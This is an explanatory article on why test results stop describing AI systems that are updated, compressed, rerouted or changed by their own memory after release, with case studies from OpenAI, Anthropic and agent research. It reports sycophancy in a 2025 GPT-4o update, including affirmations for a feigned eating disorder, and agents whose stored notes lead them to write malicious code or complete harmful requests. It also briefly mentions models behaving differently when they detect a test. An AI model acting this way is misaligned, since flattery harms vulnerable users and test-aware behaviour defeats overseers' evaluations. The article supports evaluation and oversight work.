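# Evaluating AI systems that change after release and cannot be re-examined directly

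## Why a test result can stop describing the system

Companies, regulators and researchers test AI systems to learn what the systems can do and how they behave. Testers may give biology problems to a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. They may ask an agent, which is a language model with tools and some freedom to act, to fix a software fault, or they may try to talk a chatbot into giving dangerous advice. The score goes into a report that other people rely on, such as a hospital choosing a product or an official deciding whether to allow a release.

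A test result can be accurate when it is recorded and still be a poor guide to the system months later. Most of these products run on the provider's own computers, so the provider can change them at any time without the customer installing anything. The conditions of use also differ from those of the test. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that most tests before release take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use.

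### One system on two dates

Suppose an insurer plans to let customers ask an AI assistant about their claims. In January 2026, the insurer tests whether the assistant ever reveals one customer's details to another, and the assistant passes. In December, customers still use an assistant with the same name, but any of its parts may have changed.

| Part | What it does | A possible difference by December |
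|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, learned in training, from which the model computes its replies | The provider has trained the model further, or runs it at lower numerical precision to save money |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the customer's words | The insurer has added a page on flood claims |
| Filters | Separate programs that block some requests and replies | The provider has loosened a filter that refused too many harmless questions |
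| Routing | Software that chooses which model answers a request | Short questions now go to a cheaper model |
| Tools and retrieval | Programs the model can run and documents it can search | The assistant can now open customers' files |
| Memory | Notes and files from earlier conversations | Eleven months of notes have piled up |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model and pick each word of a reply | Each reply now gets less computing time |

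Together, these make up the deployed system, meaning everything that shapes what a user receives. The provider controls some parts and the insurer others, while the memory grows through ordinary use without anyone deciding to change it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts such changes into a model layer (the weights), a system layer (prompts, filters, routing, tools) and a surface layer. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, so a test of the API may not describe the chatbot even on the day of the test.

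Drift is any change over time in a deployed system's behaviour, whatever its cause. One possible cause is a silent update, a change that affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose with a version and a date.

The same model name can refer to different systems at different times. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that the provider intends never to point to another version. An alias is a name that the provider may point to a different snapshot over time. In July 2026, for example, requests to the alias `gpt-5.6` went to `gpt-5.6-sol`, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Aliases and snapshot identifiers can look alike. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for a dated snapshot, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Even a snapshot identifier fixes only the model, not the whole deployed system.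 Anthropic promises in the same document to keep a snapshot's weights fixed, but warns that the router, the safety filters and the software that picks each word can change, occasionally causing small differences in behaviour.

The people around the system change too. Zhang and Esposito (2026) point out in *Reliability of AI Agents* that the users of an agent and the judges who score it may differ from one test to the next. If the insurer reports that 4% of conversations end in a complaint, a new group of customers can make that figure wrong even if the software stays the same.

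### From the test to the later system

Write S₀ for the deployed system at time 0, the date of the test, and Sₜ for the system in use at a later time t. The evaluator has a result from S₀ and wants to know whether Sₜ has some property P. For the insurer, P is that the assistant keeps customers' details apart. Getting from the one to the other takes three assumptions:

- Sameness: Sₜ matches S₀ in every respect that bears on P.
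- Measurement: the test measured P, and not something that merely tends to go along with it.
- Observability: P could already show at time 0, to evaluators with the methods they had.

Whether a system is still the same after an update depends on the property being tested. A new filter on personal data matters a great deal to the insurer's question but hardly at all to whether the assistant can spell. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) defines temporal validity as the period over which a test result remains a true description of the system in use, and makes the point that this period belongs to the result, not the model. Two results from the same afternoon can therefore have different temporal validity, because an update may invalidate only one of them.

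To check that users get the system named in a test report, an outsider needs a chain of custody, a checkable link between the two. Abraham and Bucknall looked for one at nine providers and found no complete chain. Readers often can't tell when a system was tested, either. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 18.4% of those they could read in full stated the evaluation date. A different answer at a later date doesn't prove that the system changed, since most language models can give different answers to the same question on the same day. Evaluators therefore use a null test, which compares an unchanged system with itself to show how much apparent change is noise.

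A test can fail to measure the intended property even before the system changes. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe construct validity as whether a system of measurement assesses the property it claims to assess. They treat the extension of evidence to other people, settings and periods separately, as external validity, which includes whether the system is still the same as the one tested. Construct validity is hard to establish for tests of dangerous abilities, because evaluators cannot ask a model to carry out a real attack and must use a stand-in task. According to Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, the stand-in is adequate only if any system that fails it is also unable to do the dangerous thing. If the system could cause the same harm by another route, a failing score is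 weak evidence that it is safe. A model may also behave differently during a test if it can tell the test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Limits on what testers can observe weaken negative results more than positive ones. If the insurer's assistant had disclosed one address in January, the insurer would have known for certain that it could. A thousand conversations without a disclosure show only that these testers, with these questions, did not cause one. Safety tests mostly aim for negative results like this. Barnett and Thiergart observe that developers' safety plans overlook this weakness by assuming that if evaluators cannot get a model to perform a task, the model probably lacks the underlying ability.

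Each of the three assumptions can fail separately, and the reported score looks the same whichever has failed. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore focuses on what claim the score supports, under which conditions and on what assumptions, rather than on the score itself.

### When nobody can repeat the test

The obvious way to resolve doubt about an old result is to rerun the test, but for several reasons this may be impossible, or the only version that can still be run may measure something else.

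The version that was tested may no longer be in service. The snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` was available to evaluators throughout January 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists its shutdown date as 11 December 2026. The same page says OpenAI's own Evals platform will shut down on 30 November, so some evaluators will lose both the platform and the model within two weeks. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but has committed to preserving the weights of its models. Even so, its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the drawbacks of retirement. Preserved weights can be examined later, but only if whoever holds them allows it.

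An evaluator can also lose access to a model that is still running. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms of use that restrict benchmarking outright or could plausibly do so through clauses about competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a competing-products clause, and press reports at the time named benchmarking among the concerns.

More often, outsiders can still send questions and see the replies, perhaps with a model name filled in by the provider. They cannot see the weights, the production system prompt or the route a request took. Some APIs let users turn down the randomness in the replies. This removes some variation within one snapshot, as Abraham and Bucknall explain, but it does not guarantee an exact repeat of an old test, because the snapshot itself may have changed. A second test in December under these conditions can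 measure the system well at that time, but it cannot alone establish why the result differs from January's or whether January's result was right.

Agents also accumulate state, meaning the files, notes, installed programs and half-finished work that earlier tasks leave behind. If nobody saved that state, a fresh copy of the agent is a different system from the one that misbehaved, even with identical weights. Saving it takes deliberate work. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a test of coding agents that take over another agent's unfinished work, recorded every terminal command of the earlier agent, replayed the commands in a clean environment, and stored the resulting files and running processes so that each new trial could start from an identical copy. Benchmarks more commonly discard state between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, finds that even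 the benchmarks closest to real use reset identity, consent and governance whenever a new task begins.

Finally, testing a system can affect its later results. The provider may keep the questions sent to a snapshot and train a later model on them, even though the test leaves the snapshot's own weights unchanged. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) warned that most companies behind closed models reserved the right to do this, which compromises the questions for any later use. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviewed 255 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets had reached the models in a form that OpenAI could use for training. The count does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but if a later model scores better on those datasets, it is hard to tell whether the model improved or had seen the questions before. The problem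 can arise sooner with an agent that has memory, because its notes on Tuesday may still contain a record of Monday's test.

### Why a property can appear late

If the insurer's assistant discloses a customer's address in December, drift is one possible explanation, but the disclosure could also have happened without any change to the software.

The system may not have had the property in January. Further training can give a model a new ability, a new tool can give it access to customers' files, and a year of notes can contain details it could not have disclosed before. But further training does not always add an ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes already accessible behaviours more likely from training that extends the range of behaviours a model can reach. Only the second kind of training supports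 the conclusion that the ability was absent when the system was tested in January.

A test can also miss a property the system already has if nothing in the test triggers it. For example, the assistant might mix up files only when two customers with the same name write in the same hour, and the test might not have included such a pair. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists shifting data, users who adapt to the system and unintended uses among the conditions that arise only in deployment. It gives the example of Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which users steered into posting abuse. Evaluators can imitate the triggers they think of, but Barnett and Thiergart consider full coverage difficult where the danger comes from human misusers, and harder still where an autonomous system might find routes to harm that no human considered.

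A third possibility is that nobody yet knew how to bring the behaviour out. Evaluators use prompts, tools and training to try to show what a model can do, which is called elicitation, and their methods improve after a model's release. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a statement about a model's capability that omits the elicitation describes only one test configuration. They cite work by the evaluation organisation METR in which the choice of elicitation made a much larger difference on certain agent tasks than the choice of model version.

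Sometimes the behaviour is also visible long before its consequences. The assistant's advice on how to word a claim may read well in January and lead to rejected claims in the autumn. Rao and colleagues report that the correct answers needed to score a deployed system often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never come, and that some effects are so spread out that only long tracking would reveal them. Rerunning the old model helps little in these cases. The insurer needs records of which customers received which advice, and from which version.

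The old system is the best evidence for assessing the other explanations. Suppose a researcher in December finds a phrasing that extracts the address. If the January snapshot still runs, with its January prompt, filters, tools and memory, the researcher can try the phrasing there. If the old system also discloses the address, the weakness was already present and the January testers missed it. If it refuses, the weakness probably arose later, although the old system might disclose it in response to a phrasing that nobody has tried. Without the January system, the remaining evidence may not be enough to tell a missed weakness from a new one.

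### Sealed tests and delayed tests

In a sealed test, evaluators fix the questions and keep them secret until the developer has frozen the system. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an examination of this type in which even the kinds of task stay hidden. The organisers would publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted question file beforehand, so that anyone could later check that nobody had swapped the questions. Secrecy supports the measurement assumption because it makes a high score less likely to come from preparation for those particular questions. Benchmarks that keep adding recent questions, such as LiveBench, also make memorised answers less useful, but, as Cruz and Aji note, they do not require developers to freeze what they submit.

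A delayed test is one that evaluators can run, or score, only after the system has been frozen or released. A forecast is the simplest case. If a model predicts in January how many storms will strike a coast by November, nobody can score the prediction until the season is over. The question can be public from the start because there is no answer to leak. A test can be both sealed and delayed, for instance when the organisers reveal the forecasting questions only after the freeze. Delay helps with observability because it gives events and consequences time to occur, but it makes sameness less certain, since the provider may have replaced the model by the time the storms have been counted.

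## How providers change a system after release

Providers change a released system to cut costs, speed up replies, fix faults or make replies more pleasant. The public model name usually stays the same, whether they change the model, the software around it or only the chat application. When a provider publishes a retrained model as a separate version, it gives that version a new snapshot identifier, but people who use an alias or a chat application may move to the new version without noticing.

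### Further training: GPT-4 in 2023

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which is so expensive that developers rarely repeat it. Further training on example answers and feedback costs much less and shapes how the model responds to people. In 2023 OpenAI offered snapshots of GPT-4 from March and June, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared them on the same tasks. One task was to decide whether a number is prime, reasoning step by step. In the first version of the study, the March snapshot got 97.6% of 500 numbers right and the June snapshot got 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

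The 500 numbers in the test were all prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes, or zero by always answering no, even if it could not test for primes. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and repeated the test with 500 composite numbers (numbers that have divisors other than 1 and themselves). The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported no evidence of lost capability, only changed behaviour in response to certain prompts.

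Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, and the revised accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June figure supports the critics, because the study's breakdown shows that the June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite (given as 99.7% in the paper because of an addition error), and always answering "composite" would score 50%. The March figure is harder to explain as a habit of always giving the same answer. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, an overall score of 84% means that it also recognised about 70% of the composites.

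Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of composite numbers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many had an obvious small factor. The March version could rule out 16,450, for example, because it is even. The critics removed every number with a prime factor below 30.

Chen and colleagues also proposed a cause in the revision. In March, GPT-4 followed the instruction to write out its reasoning, at an average of 638 characters per answer. In June it did not follow the instruction and wrote about four characters. Without the instruction, the March and June versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%, so most of the gap came from the missing steps. The critics also found that the steps were missing, but they doubted that the steps had ever contributed much to the answers, because in transcripts from March the model listed the possible divisors and then declared the number prime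 without dividing by any of them. Chen and colleagues checked eight of the March answers by hand and judged the logic mostly sound, but eight answers are too few to settle the matter.

The programming test raised a similar problem. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's answers to 50 easy problems straight to an automatic judge, and the share that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10% with the June version. That version had wrapped its code in the marks that chat windows use to display code, which the judge could not run. After the critics complained that nobody had checked the code itself, Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text in a revision and found that the share of correct solutions had risen from 52% to 70%. Which figure matters depends on the use. A product that runs each reply as it arrives would have broken in June, while a programmer copying code out of a chat window would have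 received correct solutions more often.

Between March and June, the share of opinion-survey questions that GPT-4 answered also fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, and the share of a set of sensitive questions that it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. Chen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer, but an outside observer may not be able to tell whether a model was retrained to refuse or a new filter is blocking its answers.

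### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A dated snapshot at least shows that something is new, but OpenAI repeatedly retrained GPT-4o in the ChatGPT application under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. Engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them in one model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

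The April 2025 update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked useful individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal that had held sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when a user feigning an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them.

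Before release, the model had looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the A/B test was a poor check for it because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overrode them because the test results were favourable.

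OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a ChatGPT user could have talked to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it prominently. It published its detailed explanation on 2 May, eight days after the rollout began.

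### Compression

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. This saves money but adds a small rounding error to each weight. People who download a compressed model can usually tell from the file name, but a company that hosts the model can compress it without changing the name. Developers generally evaluate the full-precision model. Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that the results are then applied to the compressed version, which is rarely evaluated separately.

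For *QuantiBias* (2026), Ferrara compressed Qwen3.6-27B, a model with publicly available weights, from 16 bits per weight to as few as 1.1. At every compression level tested, the model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and avoided the biased option in about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions. Ferrara also gave the compressed versions open-ended requests in eight languages and had a model from another company judge whether the replies endorsed a stereotype. It judged that 23.8% of replies did so at about 5 bits, 26.7% at about 3 bits and 26.6% at about 1 bit. A compressed model can therefore pass the usual refusal tests while endorsing stereotypes in about a quarter of its open-ended replies.

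This experiment does not show that compression caused the stereotypes, because Ferrara reports no open-ended result for the uncompressed model, whose rate may have been just as high. The trend also depended on the judge. The rate rose from 4.2% to 7.8% with heavier compression when scored by a judge from the same model family as the tested model, but stayed almost flat when scored by the outside judge. Ferrara calls the rise provisional. A separate test of biased writing gives somewhat better support, since the rate scored by the outside judge rose from 13.5% to 23.0% between the 5-bit and 3-bit versions. Earlier work by Rath and Maliakkal, which Ferrara cites, gives more direct evidence. They found that compression to three bits turned between 6% and 21% of previously unbiased multiple-choice answers into stereotypical ones.

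Ferrara's explanation for why some behaviours would survive compression better than others depends on how close the model was to answering differently. Let *m* be the gap between the scores of the model's preferred reply and the alternative, and let σ be the typical shift that rounding causes in this gap. The probability that the answer flips is then about Φ(−*m*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each bit removed doubles σ. If *m* is four times σ, the answer flips in about one in 30,000 cases. Removing two bits quadruples σ, so *m* equals the new σ and the answer flips in about 16% of cases. If *m* was 16 times σ before the two bits were removed, the answer would still flip in only about one in 30,000 cases afterwards.

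Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, which should produce wide gaps, but they seldom train them not to volunteer stereotypes. Ferrara found the curve consistent with three measured points, which are too few to confirm it.

### Routing and serving software: Anthropic's bugs of 2025

Changes outside the model can affect its replies as much as changes to the model itself. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's replies worse, although customers were still requesting the same models by the same names. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail.

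From 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long documents. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably be sent there again with the next one. On Google's cloud service, the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so two customers using the same model could have had quite different experiences.

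The other two faults began in late August and affected how the software picked each token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. A misconfiguration occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies. Separately, engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem behind it. This exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

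Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks missed all this, as did its practice of releasing changes to a small group first. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed. The routing fault would also have been hard to detect at first. Of 1,000 benchmark questions sent through the live service in early August, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to stand out from ordinary variation. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

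Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. On 9 September, the software developer Willison (2025) quoted a status notice that gave dates for the Sonnet 4 problem. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. It published the full account on 17 September, 43 days after the routing error began.

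### Reasoning effort and system prompts: Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code is an Anthropic program in which a model reads, edits and runs a user's software. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to the program that made the model seem worse to users. The table is based on Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| What Anthropic changed | Dates | What users noticed | Why internal checks did not stop it |
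|---|---|---|---|
| It lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The tool seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for shorter waits |
| It deleted old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour, and a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated changes hid it from staff |
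| It added word limits to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Several weeks of tests showed no loss, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation |

The change to reasoning effort differs from the others because Anthropic detected its effect in testing and told users about it in the product. The company had misjudged how much users would mind. The deletion bug is a clearer failure of testing because it passed human and automated code review and several kinds of software test. Engineers needed more than a week to find its cause. Staff had been using builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one, which InfoQ (2026) lists among the reasons internal use did not expose the faults.

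Users again complained before Anthropic had diagnosed the problem. Some told the press that they had cancelled their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026). One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. InfoQ notes that the symptoms she described closely match Anthropic's explanation, although the company did not confirm all her claims. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March and published its findings on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change.

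The models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, kept the same names throughout those weeks. But Claude Code has its own version number, and Anthropic linked the fix for the deletion bug to version 2.1.101. A tester who had recorded this number along with the model name could tell whether a result came before or after the fix.

### The chat application and the API

The Claude Code changes did not affect the API, so an evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in April would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's products also differ in this way. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with what the API returns under the names that OpenAI provides for studying ChatGPT's models. A language model played a trusting user drawn to conspiracy theories or showing signs of mania. Research assistants pasted each of its messages into the ChatGPT application by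 hand. Each combination of model and interface had 14 conversations of 20 turns, and two people graded every reply.

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the application. Its score for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, was 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in the application, where it also directed the user to outside help about 40 times as often. GPT-5 scored slightly lower through the API (1.95) than in the application (2.26), but the difference was well within the margin of error. An evaluator therefore cannot predict what chat users will see by adjusting API results by a fixed amount. Routing may be one reason for such gaps. OpenAI has announced that ChatGPT may pass sensitive conversations to a different model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this happens through the API.

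Kirgis and colleagues also compared their GPT-5 results from the API in October 2025 with results from mid-August, soon after the model's launch. In August, harmful behaviours outweighed good ones, such as pushing back or suggesting help, by about ten to one. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Different teams ran the two tests. The August results came from SpiralBench, a benchmark by Sam Paech, who later joined Kirgis and colleagues as a co-author. The comparison covers only the 14 opening prompts that both tests used.

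A change at OpenAI is a likelier explanation for the reversal than a difference in procedure, though procedure could have produced some of it. GPT-4o's API scores were roughly the same on both dates, and a change in procedure would probably have moved them too, but 14 conversations is a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues describe the version as unchanged, but the name they tested, `gpt-5-chat-latest`, is an alias. According to OpenAI's documentation, it points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is currently using, so customers who chose it had no promise that the model would stay the same.

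### Fixed snapshots and mistaken complaints

Providers do promise this for snapshots. Anthropic, as described earlier, commits to keeping a snapshot's weights fixed, and none of the cases above shows a provider secretly replacing the weights behind a snapshot identifier. The GPT-4 study compared two snapshots with different dates, so a customer who stayed on the March snapshot would not have received the June behaviour, although OpenAI then kept snapshots available for only a few months. The study is sometimes cited as evidence that a snapshot itself changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), for example, describes its programming result as a change without any change of version.

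Chishti and colleagues report that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. Their evidence is thin because they used a web interface that shows no snapshot identifier, and because some of their prompts passed on one run and failed on another anyway.

A system's behaviour can change even when its weights do not, as the serving bugs of 2025 showed. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This statement is compatible with those bugs because it concerns deliberate decisions, but outsiders cannot check it.

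People can also perceive a decline where none has occurred. In 2023 many users were convinced that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which the company denied. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of the flaws, and the AI as Normal Technology article reports that sceptics favoured this explanation. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints about Claude Code were based on real problems. The complaints in 2023 and 2026 sounded much alike, and in 2025 and 2026 even Anthropic's own engineers needed weeks to distinguish the justified complaints from the ones users usually make.

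A null test, which runs the same version twice, can at least rule out chance as the explanation for a difference between versions. Chen and colleagues gave the opinion survey to the March version of GPT-3.5 twice, and 2.8% of its answers differed between the two runs. For the June version, 7.0% differed. By comparison, 27% of the answers changed between the March and June versions.

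## Systems that change through their own use

A null test assumes that the system stays the same between its two runs. An agent that keeps notes can break this assumption, because each task it completes may alter how it handles the next, even if the provider changes nothing.

Use can change a system over three timescales. Within a conversation, the model receives all the earlier messages along with each new one, so its replies can shift as the text grows. This effect normally ends when the user opens a new chat. Stored memory lasts longer. An agent writes notes or small programs after one task and reads them before another, perhaps months later. Finally, a provider can adjust the model's weights based on how people react to its replies. This change affects everyone who uses the model and carries over to later versions.

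### Within a conversation

For a study of long conversations, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to fifteen models. The messages came from an invented user, stressed, isolated and short of sleep, whose odd experiences grow into psychotic beliefs that partly concern the AI itself. The script did not adapt to the replies, so every model faced the same user. Four trained psychology students rated 449 daily replies on a scale from naive engagement with the user's ideas to a stable view of them as signs of illness. (The 450th reply is missing because Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day.)

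No model treated the user's state as a clinical matter in the first two days. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7, GPT-4o on day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on day 26. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. A two-day test would have found no difference between the fifteen models on this point, and a ten-day test would have grouped GPT-4o with the models that never recognised the problem.

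Models that identified the problem did not always give protective advice. GPT-5.1 Instant's clinical assessment was stable by day 21, but it never suggested that the user step away from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested this on 28 of the 30 days, starting so early that Sterna and colleagues call its response premature.

The study ran only one conversation per model, so it cannot show how much a second run would have differed. The messages also became more alarming, so a change on day 21 may be a reaction to that day's message and not to the twenty before it. An evaluator could test this by sending the same message in a new chat. Length seems to matter under hostile pressure. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that three models with fixed weights gave safe responses 85–100% of the time at first, but only 15–44% of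 the time by their 51st reply to a persistent adversary.

### Notes and skills that agents write for themselves

An agent with memory typically summarizes each finished task in a short note. When a new task arrives, software picks out the most relevant notes and adds them to the prompt. The model's weights stay the same.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether such notes affect safety. They gave a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of practice at repairing real software, during which it wrote down strategies that had worked. Then they asked it for malicious code, with and without those strategies in the prompt. Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of requests and the attack succeeded in 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and the attack succeeded in 20.6%. In the remaining 25%, the agent did not refuse, but the attack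 failed.

A single event can also change an agent's behaviour. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that a customer had received an unjustified refund shortly before and had given the agent a high rating. The agent had learned from this to associate refunds with good ratings. This was one simulated history with ten questions per check, so it shows that a sudden change can happen, but not how often. An evaluator who tested this agent at round 50 and approved it for the next 50 rounds would have been wrong by round 60.

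Agents can also store programs they write, often called skills or tools. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second task was riskier. For example, the new archive might contain a file path designed to reach outside the chosen folder. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the checks the new task required.

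Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that even harmless experience can make an agent's memory dangerous. They let agents built on seven models practise only ordinary tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the agents built up a memory.

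| Model | Browser, before | Browser, after | Household, before | Household, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 61.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 | 76.0 | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 | 73.0 | 20.4 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 77.0 | 15.6 | 21.2 |

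On another set of web tasks, the rate also rose for all seven models, by between 1.8 and 6.7 percentage points.

Long prompts can make models less reliable regardless of their content, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. The notes raised the success rate of harmful browser requests to GPT-4o from 37% to 51%, while the extra instructions raised it only to 38%. The other models showed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that the notes' content caused most of the effect.

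Zhao and colleagues also read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe. Most of the notes involved described how to complete a task but not when to stop. In a minority of cases, including 39% of the newly unsafe household cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the notes had only corrected formatting mistakes that used to prevent the agent from finishing. The agent's earlier "safe" results in these cases came from those mistakes, so the original test had not measured its caution.

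When Zhao and colleagues retested agents every 20 steps, the rate of successful attacks rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. Giving the agents memories of refusing harmful requests limited the rise, but they then completed fewer harmless tasks. An evaluator who sent only harmful requests would have seen only the improvement.

Shao and colleagues partly reversed the damage by telling their coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. Successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%.

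### Checking each update

One safeguard is to test every new note or skill before the agent keeps it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, examined how well this works for agents that trade in a simulated market. Each agent had five opportunities to revise its memory or skills, while the underlying model stayed fixed. Lin and colleagues tested a read-only copy of the agent before the first opportunity and after each one, and built 1,800 task sequences for such tests.

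In part of their study, Lin and colleagues had an agent propose several versions of a skill, and a rule decided whether to save one or keep the old skill. They then tested every version on unseen episodes. The check made at the time of the update agreed with the later results in only 56.9% of cases under a permissive rule and 55.8% under a stricter one. If each verdict was either "better" or "worse", a coin toss would have agreed 50% of the time.

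The stricter rule halved harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but it passed over a better version in 16.5% of cases, compared with none under the permissive rule. It was more stable mostly because it accepted far fewer updates. An agent's own check on an update is weak evidence that the update will help on new tasks. However, trading results don't measure safety, and a company with large test suites may predict later behaviour better than these agents did.

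### Testing copies and running many histories

Evaluators can combine the methods of these studies into a procedure for testing an agent that keeps learning:

1. Save the agent's complete state, including its memory, skills, files and settings, along with the identifier of the model. Later examiners will need this record too.
2. Make a copy for each test and leave the original untouched.
3. Test the copy where it cannot write to the original's memory or to any files and accounts that the two share, so that the original keeps no record of the test.
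4. Let the original continue working, and repeat the test on a new copy at fixed intervals, such as every 20 tasks.
5. Start many agents from the same initial state and give each a different history, meaning a different sequence of tasks and users.
6. Report the worst history as well as the average, and the share of histories that crossed a limit set in advance.

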